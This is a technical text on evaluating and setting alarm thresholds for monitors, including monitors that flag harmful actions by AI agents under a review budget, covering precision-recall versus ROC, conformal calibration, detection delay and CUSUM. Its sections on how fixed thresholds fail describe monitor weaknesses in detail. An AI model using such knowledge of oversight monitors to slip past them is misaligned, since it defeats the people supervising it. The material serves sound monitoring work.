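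Papers on monitors for image classifiers often report "false positives at 95% recall". Much of this research counts safe inputs as positive. The 95% is then the share of safe inputs that the monitor accepts, and the "false positives" are unsafe inputs that it accepts. Dang and colleagues, who count unsafe inputs as positive, call the same measure the false-negative rate at a 95% true-negative rate.

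Under this definition, the figure is the share of harm that the monitor misses when it raises false alarms on 5% of safe items. On the platform, that would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day, fifty times the review budget. The bell-curve and pattern monitors score almost the same, at 36% and 38%, but one catches four times as many harmful actions as the other within the budget.

The 5% convention is not a good guide to setting a threshold either. In 216 experiments, Dang and colleagues compared the 5% threshold with one chosen to balance recall against false positives. The 5% threshold had better precision but worse recall, and was worse on both of their combined measures. Their test data contained many unsafe inputs, so a threshold that was too strict there would still be far too loose on the platform.

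If a paper counts harmful items as positive, the phrase literally means the false-positive rate at which the monitor catches 95% of harmful items. This figure is useful to an owner who must reach 95% recall. For the bell-curve monitor it is 36%, which means about 360,000 false alarms a day, so that owner would need a different monitor. Neither version of the figure gives recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

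### Do rare events call for precision-recall curves?

Davis and Goadrich argued in 2006 that ROC curves can give an "overly optimistic view" when one class is much larger than the other, because even a large increase in false positives barely changes the false-positive rate. If false alarms on the platform doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 a day at 90% recall, precision would fall from 8% to 4%, but the ROC point would move right by only 0.1 percentage points, which is a tenth of a millimetre on a plot 10 centimetres wide.

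Saito and Rehmsmeier made a similar case with simulated scores. At one threshold, their classifier found 500 of 1,000 positives and wrongly flagged 160 of 1,000 negatives. With 10,000 negatives, it wrongly flagged 1,600. The ROC point is the same in both cases, but precision is about 75% in the first and 25% in the second. They also built two classifiers with equal areas of 0.8 under the ROC curve, one of which was clearly better among the highest scores. The precision-recall curves of the two classifiers looked different, and so did the areas under them.

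Two papers from 2024 dispute conclusions others have drawn from these arguments. In one, Richardson and colleagues simulated three classifiers on 10,000 items with positive-to-negative ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. Each classifier's typical area under the ROC curve was the same at all three ratios, while its area under the precision-recall curve changed greatly. They conclude that rare positives do not inflate the ROC curve, because it describes the classifier independently of the base rate. The precision-recall curve describes how the classifier performs on a particular dataset.

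McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, compare the two areas directly. Their result can be written as

ROC area = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − harmless share × average of (false-positive rate / alarm rate).

Both averages use each harmful action's score in turn as the threshold, and the alarm rate is the share of all actions that score above it. Few actions score above a high threshold, so dividing by the alarm rate gives extra weight to high-scoring false positives.

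Suppose an engineer improves the monitor so that, in the 25-action sample, the harmful action scored 0.81 moves above the harmless one scored 0.88. The ROC area rises by 0.01, and the precision-recall area, calculated as the average precision at the five harmful actions, rises from 0.76 to 0.81. If the engineer instead swaps the lowest harmful action with the harmless one just above it, the ROC area again rises by 0.01, but the precision-recall area rises by only about 0.01.

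McDermott and colleagues therefore argue that the choice between the areas under the two curves should depend on which mistakes matter, regardless of how rare positives are. They recommend the ROC area when misses are very harmful, as in early cancer screening, because the threshold will be low and ranking mistakes among the highest scores will not change who is missed. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are very costly, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests, if fairness between groups is not a concern.

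When people review an agent monitor's alarms, the review budget forces a high threshold even though misses are serious, so ranking mistakes among low scores don't change what gets reviewed. The full ROC area is a poor choice here because it gives those mistakes as much weight as any others. The precision-recall area suits the monitor's owner better, but it still averages over thresholds the owner won't use. Richardson and colleagues recommend the partial ROC area when only the highest scores matter, and the owner can set its limit from the review budget.

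Choosing monitors by precision-recall area can also favour groups in which harm is common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose the change that most improved either the ROC area or the precision-recall area. Choosing by precision-recall area mainly helped the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it worsened ranking within the 1% group. On four real datasets, the effect was stronger where the groups' base rates differed more, and results were mixed where the rates were similar. A platform that selects monitors this way might improve detection for customers with frequent incidents and neglect those with rare ones.

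Part of the dispute comes from missing or inaccurate citations. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claimed the area under the precision-recall curve is a better summary when positives are rare. Of these, 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. Papers most often credited the claim to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended precision-recall curves for such data but did not say that the area under them was the better summary.

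The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that people can easily misread a ROC plot when only a small part of it matters. But anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from the plot, as their critics point out. A monitor's owner can use the ROC curve to apply test results to deployment, and a precision-recall curve at the deployment base rate to show reviewers what to expect.

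### Correcting a precision-recall curve for the base rate

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful actions than real traffic, because a test with realistic proportions would need 10,000 actions for each harmful one. Suppose an owner tests a monitor on 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless actions. At one threshold, it flags 700 harmful actions and 9 harmless ones, so recall is 70%, the false-positive rate is 0.1% and precision is 98.7%. In deployment, where one action in 10,000 is harmful, the same threshold would have a precision of 6.5%.

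To correct the curve, the owner gives each harmless test action more weight. The test set has 9 harmless actions for each harmful one, while the platform has 9,999, so each false alarm in the test should count as 9,999/9, or 1,111, false alarms. With 700 harmful actions caught and 9 false alarms in the test, corrected precision is 700/(700 + 9 × 1,111), or 6.5%. The owner repeats this calculation at every threshold. Recall stays the same, so each point on the curve moves straight down.

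The area under the original curve can't be corrected for the base rate in one step. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the precision of random scores from the area, dividing by it, and rescaling between it and 1, but each result still depended on the base rate. The base rate's effect on the area depends on the shape of the curve, so the owner has to redraw the curve and recalculate the area.

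The correction also magnifies chance variation in the number of false alarms. If the test had produced 6 false alarms instead of 9, corrected precision would be 9.5%, and with 12 it would be 5%. Both counts are quite likely for a monitor whose true false-positive rate is 0.1%.

Reweighting works only if the harmless actions in the test resemble those in deployment. Richardson and colleagues found that adding random negatives to a test set left the ROC area unchanged, but adding only very low-scoring negatives raised it, although the model was the same. Easy test cases could inflate an agent monitor's results in the same way. If a monitor raises 10 false alarms on 1,000 harmless shell commands, its false-positive rate is 1%. Adding 9,000 harmless file reads that all score near zero would reduce the rate to 0.1%, but the monitor would be just as likely to raise a false alarm on a shell command.

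### Plotting delay against false alarms

Neither curve shows detection delay. Suppose a memory leak lasts 60 minutes and two monitors check for it once a minute. One flags the first 30 minutes and the other flags the last 30. Both have 50% recall, and if they also have the same false alarms, their points on both plots are identical, even though the second monitor detects the leak half an hour later.

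Fawcett and Provost (1999), in *Activity Monitoring*, studied tasks in which a system watches a stream of data for a change that calls for action. Their activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve plots detection delay against the rate of false alarms. In slides also titled *Activity Monitoring*, Provost (2001) gives the example of a phone account on which a thief made five calls over 44 hours. An alarm after the first call could have stopped the other four, but after the fifth it would have been too late. Provost recommends counting false alarms per unit of time.

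Jiang, Cooper and Neill (2009), in *Generalized AMOC Curves For Evaluation and Improvement of Event Surveillance*, describe how to build the curve for a system that detects disease outbreaks:

1. Collect scores from a period with no real outbreak, and count the days above a threshold. These are the false alarms.
2. Add a simulated outbreak to the same data and find the first day on which the score exceeds the threshold.
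3. Repeat this for many outbreaks and average the delays.
4. Plot the average delay against the false-alarm rate, then move to the next threshold.

The curve of detection delay against false alarms per year usually slopes down to the right, and a better monitor has a lower curve. An owner who can handle six false alarms a year reads the delay at that point on the curve.

Jiang and colleagues added simulated outbreaks of two diseases, 240 of each, to a year of emergency department visits from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about 580 a day. They also varied how users respond to alerts. With one detection program, SaTScan, waiting for two alert days in a row before investigating led to faster detection of influenza at every false-alarm rate they tested. This can happen because ignoring isolated spikes allows a lower threshold for the same number of false alarms. An AMOC curve that assumes each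 alert is investigated separately can therefore underestimate how well a monitor performs when its users respond differently.

### Faults that the monitor never catches

A missed fault has no detection delay, so an average delay can easily omit it. Suppose a monitor's owner tests three thresholds on the same five memory leaks, each lasting 60 minutes.

| Threshold | False alarms a week | Delay on each leak, in minutes | Average over detected leaks | Average with a miss counted as 60 | Median over all five |
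|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 2, 4, 5, 12, 30 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 5 |
| Medium | 5 | 4, 7, 9, 25, missed | 11.3 | 21 | 9 |
| High | 1 | 6, 10, 14, missed, missed | 10 | 30 | 14 |

The average over detected leaks makes the high threshold look fastest, although it was slower on every leak. Its average leaves out the two hardest leaks, which it missed and which take longest to detect at the other thresholds. An AMOC curve built from this average would suggest that the owner could have both fewer false alarms and faster detection.

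Jiang and colleagues count a missed outbreak as its full duration plus an optional penalty. Without a penalty, this method ranks the three thresholds correctly. However, 60 minutes is the shortest delay a missed leak could have had, so the true average is higher by an unknown amount. A penalty makes up for this, but somebody has to choose its size. With a penalty of 60 minutes, the average for the high threshold would rise from 30 to 54 minutes.

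Medical statisticians have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They treat those patients' survival times as censored, meaning that they know only a lower limit. Similarly, a miss is a censored delay of "more than 60 minutes". We can still compute the median delay, without adding a penalty for misses, as long as the monitor catches more than half of the faults. In the table, the median rises with the threshold, as it should.

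Censoring also helps when the owner watches some faults for less time than others. Suppose that at the high threshold, an engineer restarted one of the two missed servers after 12 minutes for an unrelated reason. Leaving out that leak gives a detection rate of 75% by minute 14, and counting it as a miss gives 60%. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool for censored data, uses the leak only for as long as someone was watching it:

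- At minute 6, the monitor detects one of five leaks, which leaves 80% undetected.
- At minute 10, it detects one of the remaining four, which leaves 80% × 3/4 = 60%.
- At minute 12, the restarted server drops out, and the estimate does not change.
- At minute 14, the monitor detects one of the remaining two, which leaves 60% × 1/2 = 30%.

The estimated detection rate by minute 14 is therefore 70%. This estimate assumes that the restart had nothing to do with how hard the leak was to detect. If engineers tend to restart servers with obvious leaks, the method will underestimate the monitor's detection rate.

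An owner with a firm delay limit can use a simpler measure, the share of faults that the monitor catches in time. If the limit is 18 minutes, as in the earlier archive example, the low threshold catches four of the five leaks in time, and the medium and high thresholds each catch three. The medium threshold also catches a fourth leak, but only after 25 minutes. If a late alarm has no value, the high threshold is better than the medium one, because it catches as many leaks in time with one-fifth as many false alarms.

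### Scores that credit a whole fault for one late hit

Researchers who study anomalies in time series often label every minute of a fault as positive and calculate precision and recall over minutes. A monitor that raises only one alarm per fault would then have very low recall, even if that alarm came immediately. To avoid this, some researchers use point adjustment, which counts every minute of a fault as detected if the monitor flags at least one of them. An alarm in the last minute of a 60-minute fault then counts as 60 detected minutes, the same as an alarm in the first minute.

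This rule also raises the score of a monitor that guesses at random. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in a random 5% of minutes during a week with ten 60-minute leaks. Its chance of raising an alarm during a given leak is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, so its adjusted recall is about 95%, compared with 5% before the adjustment. The 9,480 normal minutes produce about 474 false alarms, so adjusted precision is about 55%, compared with 6% before. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, rises from 0.05 to about 0.70.

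Choosing another published metric may not solve the problem. *Formally Exploring* (2025) defines formal requirements for evaluating time-series anomaly detection and checks 37 widely used metrics against them. Most meet only a few of the requirements and none meets them all, so the paper proposes two new metrics.

Deployers usually need only count each fault once, record the delay to the first alarm, and report false alarms per day or week. By this count, the monitor that raises alarms at random in 5% of minutes would still catch nearly every leak, with an average delay of about 20 minutes, but the report would also show its 474 false alarms a week.

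## Setting a fixed threshold from calibration data

A static threshold is an alarm limit that the owner fixes before operation and leaves unchanged until someone resets it. Scores recorded during harmless operation, known as calibration data, show which threshold would keep false alarms within the review budget. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect scores from harmless actions under the conditions of deployment, with the same agent, prompts, tools and mix of users.
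2. Have reviewers remove any harmful actions from the sample.
3. Sort the scores and set the threshold at the quantile that matches the allowed false-positive rate. For 0.1% of about 10,000 scores, this is the tenth highest.
4. Count the false alarms at that threshold on separate harmless data, preferably from a later period.

The assumed platform produces 10,000 actions in about 15 minutes, but 10,000 actions spread over several weeks make a better sample, because 15 minutes would cover few users and only one time of day. Even data that look suitable can differ from deployment data. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built a monitor for robots that learn surgical tasks from human demonstrations. Typical peak scores were 2% to 8% lower in the robots' own successful runs than in the demonstrations,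 and the scores varied less. A threshold set from the demonstrations would probably have been too high, so the team calibrated on the robots' runs.

For the second step, reviewers only need to read the highest-scoring actions, because only the highest scores affect the threshold. They can read the top 30 of the 10,000, remove the harmful ones and take the tenth-highest score among the rest.

The fourth step needs new data because the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score, so exactly nine calibration scores will exceed it however badly the sample represents deployment. If the owner also trained the monitor on harmless data, calibration needs separate harmless data, because a monitor tends to give lower scores to harmless items it was trained on, which would make the threshold too low.

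Some monitors give only whole-number scores, which limits the choice of threshold. If a language model rates actions from 0 to 10 and gives 3% of harmless ones a 10, any threshold low enough to raise alarms will have a false-positive rate of at least 3%.

### The rank rule

Suppose the owner has n harmless scores and sets the alarm to go off above the k-th largest. Suppose also that the next harmless score is exchangeable with them, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score has the same chance of taking any of the n + 1 ranks. It exceeds the k-th largest calibration score exactly when it is among the top k of all n + 1, so

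expected false-positive rate = k/(n + 1).

With 999 calibration scores and the threshold at the tenth largest, the expected false-alarm rate is 10/1,000, or 1%. This method, called conformal calibration, works for scores of any distribution. It limits false alarms even for a useless score, which would catch almost nothing.

The rule gives an average over many possible calibration sets, but an owner has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that owners with "unlucky" sets can have too many false positives for as long as they use them. For independent scores, the true rate across calibration sets follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 999 scores and k = 10, its standard deviation is

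√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,001) ≈ 0.0031,

or about 0.3 percentage points. About 7% of owners who followed this rule would have a true rate above 1.5%.

The relative spread is roughly 1/√k, so it depends on how many scores lie near or above the threshold. On the platform, all three thresholds below have an expected rate of 0.1%.

| Harmless scores | Threshold | Expected false alarms a day | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
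|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | Highest score | 1,000 | 25 to 3,700 |
| 9,999 | 10th highest | 1,000 | 480 to 1,700 |
| 99,999 | 100th highest | 1,000 | 810 to 1,200 |

An owner who needs high confidence that the false alarm rate is within the limit should use a higher-ranked calibration score as the threshold. With 9,999 scores, the fifth highest gives a 97% chance that the true rate is at most 0.1%. The expected rate is 0.05%, and the recall of the bell-curve monitor from earlier sections drops from 14% to 10%. More calibration data reduces this loss of recall. With 99,999 scores, the 84th highest gives 95% confidence and keeps recall at almost 13%.

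Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, used a similar safety margin for an agent that operates desktop software. They started with a high threshold and lowered it in steps until a binomial test on successful runs no longer gave 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below the target. For targets of 5%, 10% and 20% of successful runs, the actual rates were 2.4%, 6.6% and 15.9%. They also randomly split their 290 successful runs into fitting, calibration and test sets 200 times. The false-alarm rate on the test set exceeded the three targets in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of splits, close to the 5% that the method allows.

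These guarantees assume that the owner chose the target before seeing the scores. An owner who compares many thresholds and then picks one needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. With 1,000 calibration scores, a threshold set at the 25th most suspicious score gives an expected false alarm rate of 2.5%, but the bound from Bates and colleagues shows only that the rate is at most 3.8%, with 90% confidence.

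### How much data a low rate needs

If a monitor's true false-positive rate were 0.1%, the chance of no false alarms in 3,000 independent harmless items would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A test with no alarms in 3,000 such items therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. When there are no false alarms, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of items. Supporting the same 0.1% claim takes about 4,700 items if the test produces one false alarm, and about 17,000 if it produces ten.

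A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing the smaller test, which requires no false alarms in 3,000 items. It has a 76% chance of passing the larger one, which allows up to ten in 17,000.

Data are scarcer when each item is a whole run of a robot or agent. The owner then takes the highest score in each successful run and applies the rank rule to those maxima. With n runs, the lowest possible expected false alarm rate is 1/(n + 1). Five runs can't support a 10% limit because their lowest expected rate is 17%. A 10% limit needs at least 9 runs, and a 5% limit needs at least 19.

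Huang and colleagues calibrated on 19 runs for each of four tasks and set the threshold at the highest score reached in those runs. On 80 new successful runs, their main monitor raised 2 false alarms, both on the same task. When they retrained it from four random starting points, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Some of this variation comes from the small calibration set alone. With 19 runs, there is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

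The same approach suits a monitor that looks for lasting faults. A server's owner could take the highest score from each of 99 fault-free days and set the alarm to sound when a score exceeds the third highest of those 99. If the days are exchangeable, the monitor will raise a false alarm on about 3% of days, or roughly one day a month.

A threshold fixed in advance can also vary during a run. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses successful runs to calibrate a separate threshold for each time step of a robot's run. This could help when normal scores rise and fall at predictable times. Huang and colleagues tried both constant and varying thresholds. The constant one caught 95.6% of failures with 2.5% false alarms, and the varying one caught 87.5% with none. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant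 threshold because a robot may work at a different speed on unfamiliar tasks, and its time steps would then not match those of the calibration runs.

### Fitted distributions, round numbers and known faults

An owner with little data could fit a distribution to the scores and calculate the threshold from it. In a normal distribution, 0.1% of scores lie more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. But if the harmless scores follow an exponential distribution, 1.7% will exceed that threshold, and the platform will have about 17,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. Fitting a curve only to the highest scores usually works better, because the middle of the distribution then can't distort the fit in the tail. This method still extrapolates beyond the data when the target false alarm rate is very low.

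*Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) uses fitted distributions to set thresholds for many network monitors in advance. If the fitted distribution is right, the number of alerts provably stays manageable. On real network data, the paper found that when the number of alerts was not controlled, this was a sign that the fitted distribution was wrong. A monitor's owner can therefore check the fit by comparing the number of alarms it predicts with the number raised on new harmless data.

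A round-number threshold such as 0.5 is harder to defend. Many classifiers output a probability, and the meaning of 0.5 depends on the training data. Suppose the bell-curve monitor converts its scores into probabilities of harm. If half of its training examples were harmful, 0.5 corresponds to an original score of 1, which gives about 159,000 false alarms a day. If harmful examples were as rare in its training data as they are on the platform, 0.5 corresponds to a score of 5.6, and the monitor would catch about one harmful action every two months. The version trained on the half-harmful data would need a threshold of about 0.985 to stay within the review budget.

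A round false-alarm target such as 5% can be just as arbitrary. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that stop and reset a simulated robot arm. In its cost model, a correct alarm avoids the rest of a failed attempt, while a false one adds a reset and another attempt. Even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately, the break-even false-alarm rate was only 2.0% to 3.3%, above which it was better never to intervene. One simple monitor, with its threshold set for a 5% rate, did worse under this model than having no monitor.

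If the owner has records of past faults, they can be used to choose the threshold. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), on alarms for business processes, describes "empirical thresholding", which picks the threshold with the lowest total cost on past cases that the predictor was not trained on. This uses the owner's costs directly, but the threshold can perform poorly if future faults differ from past ones.

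A threshold set from harmless data does not depend on harmful examples, but it does not guarantee any level of recall. At the 10% false-alarm target, the monitor from Kumar and colleagues caught 42% of failed runs overall. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that used several applications and none on media-player and document tasks, where the agent tended to fail quickly and without obvious signs of trouble. An owner who calibrates on harmless data should still measure recall on any available harmful examples, separately for each type.

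### When the tuning data lack the real threat

In their 2024 study, Dang and colleagues tested how much a threshold suffers when the tuning data contain no examples of the threat. They combined three image datasets, two neural networks and four scoring methods into 24 monitors whose job was to reject misclassified images. Each monitor faced nine threats: three sets of unfamiliar objects, three kinds of image distortion and three attacks that alter images to cause errors. For each threat, the researchers tuned the threshold on four different sets:

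- normal images only
- normal images and the target threat
- normal images and the eight other threats
- normal images and all nine threats

They then tested every threshold on new normal images and new examples of the target threat.

The researchers first chose thresholds by F1 score. In 116 of 864 runs, the resulting threshold rejected every image. This can happen when most of the tuning examples are unsafe. If 90% are unsafe, rejecting everything gives a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.95. The researchers therefore balanced the data before using F1, and also tried the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and the share of safe images accepted.

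Tuning the threshold on normal images and the target threat gave the best results. Adding the eight other threats made the results worse, and with those included, also including the target made no significant difference. Without the target, the best method overall was to tune on normal images alone and optimise the g-mean. This scored higher on g-mean than tuning on normal images plus the other threats to optimise balanced F1, and about the same on F1.

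The table shows one case, an attack on a classifier of small photographs, with thresholds chosen by g-mean.

| Tuning data | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images only | 91% | 32% |
| Normal images and the target threat | 88% | 29% |
| Normal images and eight other threats | 61% | 16% |

The other threats included many odd-looking images that the classifier still got right. These images had high scores, so using the g-mean to choose a threshold that wouldn't reject them led to a higher threshold, and the monitor missed more of the real attack. The researchers picked this case partly because the results differed greatly, so it overstates the typical effect.

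The advice to use normal data alone may not apply to agent monitors. The classifiers got 7% to 27% of normal test images wrong, so even the "normal only" sets contained errors for the monitor to detect. An owner with purely harmless data can't calculate recall or the g-mean and has to use the rank rule.

*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, tuning a detector's internal settings. The study found that the choice of threat data for tuning could change which detector performed best. It instead proposes training a classifier without some of its normal classes and treating those classes as simulated threats. This generally gave results comparable to tuning on the benchmark's own threat data. On one dataset, where the threats resembled the normal images, one detector's area under the ROC curve rose from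 0.75 to 0.78 and another's fell from 0.90 to 0.87. The study tuned for this area, so it doesn't show whether simulated threats would also give a good alarm threshold.

Several monitors for robots and agents from 2025 and 2026, including those of Huang and colleagues and of Kumar and colleagues, set the threshold using only successful runs. This can lower recall. Huang and colleagues compared their calibrated thresholds with ones chosen afterwards on the test data to allow 5% false alarms. With the thresholds chosen afterwards, their own monitor's detection rate rose only from 95.6% to 96.9%, but a weaker monitor's rose from 62% to 73%. Part of the gain may come from the extra false alarms those thresholds allowed.

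A monitor's owner who knows of several types of attack can run a test like that of Dang and colleagues by tuning the threshold without one type, then measuring recall on that type. Repeating this for every type gives a rough idea of how well the monitor would detect a new type of attack.

### How a fixed threshold fails

The rank rule stops working when new harmless scores no longer resemble the calibration data. Suppose 10% of the platform's calibration actions were shell commands, and the false-positive rate was 0.9% on shell commands and 0.01% on everything else. The overall rate was then about 0.1%. If shell commands grow to 30% of traffic, the overall rate rises to 0.28%, or about 2,800 false alarms a day. The increase comes from shell commands, although their false-positive rate is still 0.9%. A separate threshold for shell commands would control that rate, but the owner would still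 have to tighten the threshold as the number of shell commands grew.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that harmful actions that reviewers overlooked in the calibration data tend to push the threshold too high, because a good monitor gives them high scores. A random sample of 10,000 actions from the platform contains about one harmful action, which would have little effect on the threshold. But if the sample came from a week with ten times as much harm, ten harmful actions could have the ten highest scores. The log would then show far fewer alarms than planned, which an owner could mistake for good performance.

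Correlated items make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose the owner tests 3,000 harmless actions without a false alarm, but they come from 30 sessions of 100 actions each. If false alarms depended entirely on the session, for example on whether the user had an unusual tool, the test would contain only 30 independent items. It would then show only that the rate is below about 10%. For weaker correlation, a standard formula gives the effective sample size:

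number of items / (1 + (items per session − 1) × correlation).

With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 actions are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the bound is 1.1% instead of 0.1%. To avoid this error, the owner can count sessions instead of actions, as Kumar and colleagues did with whole runs. All actions from one session should also go into the same set, either calibration or test.

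This problem appears in the log as bursts of alarms from a few sessions or users, and as daily totals that vary more than they would if alarms were independent. With 1,000 independent false alarms expected each day, the total would nearly always be between about 940 and 1,060, but if they came in clusters of ten, totals of 800 or 1,200 would not be unusual.

A new model or prompt can change all the scores at once. When Kumar and colleagues replaced their agent's planning model with a stronger one, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold tripled, and the monitor became worse at telling failures from successes. One of the monitor's signals is the amount of text the agent writes, so a prompt that asked for longer explanations would probably raise the scores too. Such a change appears in the log as a sudden jump in scores on the release date, across many users and types of action. If the new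 version lowers the scores instead, alarms become rare from that date.

A threshold can still work after the agent's tasks change. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that the scores of successful robot runs followed similar patterns on familiar and new tasks, which suggests that the old thresholds still worked. However, the formal guarantee covers only runs that are exchangeable with the calibration runs. The owner should recalibrate before each full release unless a rule updates the threshold automatically. The platform could collect 10,000 new scores in a day by sending 1% of its traffic to the new version.

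## Combining evidence over time before raising an alarm

When a fault lasts, a run of moderately high scores can be stronger evidence than one very high score. The standard way to add up such evidence is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for quality control.

### How CUSUM adds up scores

CUSUM compares the fault with normal operation through the likelihood ratio of each score. The natural logarithm of this ratio is positive when the score favours a fault and negative when it favours normal operation. The monitor then works as follows:

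1. Start the sum at zero.
2. Add the log-likelihood ratio of each new score.
3. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a limit.

Without the reset, the sum would keep falling during normal operation, and after a fault it would have to rise from that low value before it could trigger an alarm.

The monitor on the server from the first section reads memory use once a minute. In this example, normal readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a leak raises the mean to 1, so the log-likelihood ratio of a reading is the reading minus 0.5. The leak starts at the fifth reading, and the limit is 4.

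| Minute | Reading | Added to the sum | Sum after any reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 (leak starts) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.7 (alarm) |

About 2% of normal readings exceed 2.1, the highest reading here, so no single reading is good evidence of a leak. A limit of 4 is too low for most purposes because it would give a false alarm about every 330 readings.

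### How long CUSUM takes

Any measure of delay must account for not knowing when a fault will start. Gary Lorden's criterion uses the worst case. A monitor's worst-case delay is the largest mean delay from the start of a fault to the alarm, across all possible starting times and all possible histories of scores before the fault. Under this criterion, the best monitor has the smallest worst-case delay among all monitors whose average run length is at least some chosen value.

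CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion if the scores are independent and the owner knows their distributions before and after the fault. Its expected detection delay is longest when the fault starts while the sum is at zero.

Veeravalli and Banerjee give a simple law for this delay:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between faulty and normal scores, defined as the mean log-likelihood ratio of a score during the fault:

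D = ∫ f₁(x) ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) dx,

where f₁ is the distribution of faulty scores and f₀ that of normal ones. During a fault the sum rises by D per score on average, and a limit of ln(average run length) is always high enough to guarantee that run length. Dividing one by the other gives the delay. The law is "first-order", which means that its relative error shrinks to zero as the average run length grows. No other monitor can beat it in that limit.

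For two bell curves with the same spread, if the shift between them is measured in standard deviations, D is half its square. The table is for an average run length of 10,000 readings, or about one false alarm a week on the server.

| Shift, in standard deviations | D | CUSUM delay by the law | CUSUM delay, calculated numerically | Delay with a single-score threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 | 605 | about 6,800 |
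| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 49 | about 1,550 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 | about 305 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 | – | about 4 |

The single-score threshold has to be 3.72 to give the same average run length. After a shift of one standard deviation, only 0.33% of readings exceed 3.72, so the average wait for an alarm is about 305 readings, or five hours, compared with about a quarter of an hour for CUSUM. For a shift of three standard deviations, the difference is only two readings, and the simpler monitor would usually be good enough.

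*Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) gives the numerical delays. They are shorter than the law predicts because the law's limit is higher than necessary. For the one-standard-deviation shift, the law's limit is ln(10,000), or 9.2, but 7.4 is enough. An owner who used 9.2 would get a delay of about 18 readings and a false alarm about every 63,000 readings. The law predicts the delay poorly for very small shifts, so an owner should calculate or simulate it instead.

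CUSUM can raise fewer false alarms with very little added delay. Doubling the average run length adds ln(2)/D readings, which is 1.4 for a shift of one standard deviation. The increase is similar in the numerical results, where the delay rises from 13.5 to 14.8 readings when the average run length goes from 5,000 to 10,000. With a single-score threshold, the same change would raise the delay from about 180 readings to 305.

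Moustakides and colleagues also compared CUSUM with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for all possible starting times of a fault, whereas CUSUM uses only the most likely one. Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal for a fault that starts after a long time and many false alarms. In that case, for a shift of one standard deviation, its delay was 14.2 readings and CUSUM's was 14.3. In the worst case, CUSUM was faster by 0.9 readings. Differences this small rarely justify choosing one procedure over the other. The choice matters more for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, where the worst-case delay was 605 readings for CUSUM and 684 for Shiryaev–Roberts.

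CUSUM can also help on the assumed agent platform when harm extends over many actions. If an agent began to take only harmful actions, the bell-curve monitor would need about seven of them on average to flag one at the threshold of 3.1 that the review budget requires. A CUSUM with the same number of false alarms would need three or four. It would not help detect a single harmful action among harmless ones, because one action rarely adds enough to the sum to raise an alarm.

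### When the assumed fault is wrong

To calculate a likelihood ratio, the owner has to assume what the fault looks like. If the owner assumes a shift of m standard deviations and the real shift is s, each score during the fault adds m × (s − m/2) to the sum on average. The sum therefore rises on average only if the real shift is more than half the assumed one.

The next table uses a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation, again with an average run length of 10,000. The figures come from standard approximations.

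| Real shift | Delay with this CUSUM | Delay with a single-score threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 530 | about 3,800 |
| 0.5 | about 73 | about 1,550 |
| 1 | 15 | about 305 |
| 2 | about 5.5 | about 23 |
| 4 | about 2.6 | about 1.6 |

The CUSUM works well over a wide range of fault sizes, but it detects very large faults more slowly than necessary because each score can add only a limited amount to the sum. An owner who expects both very large and smaller faults can run a CUSUM together with a high threshold on single scores. If a fault lowers the scores, for example because a process has stopped working, this CUSUM stays near zero. Detecting such a fault requires a second sum for downward shifts, which adds false alarms.

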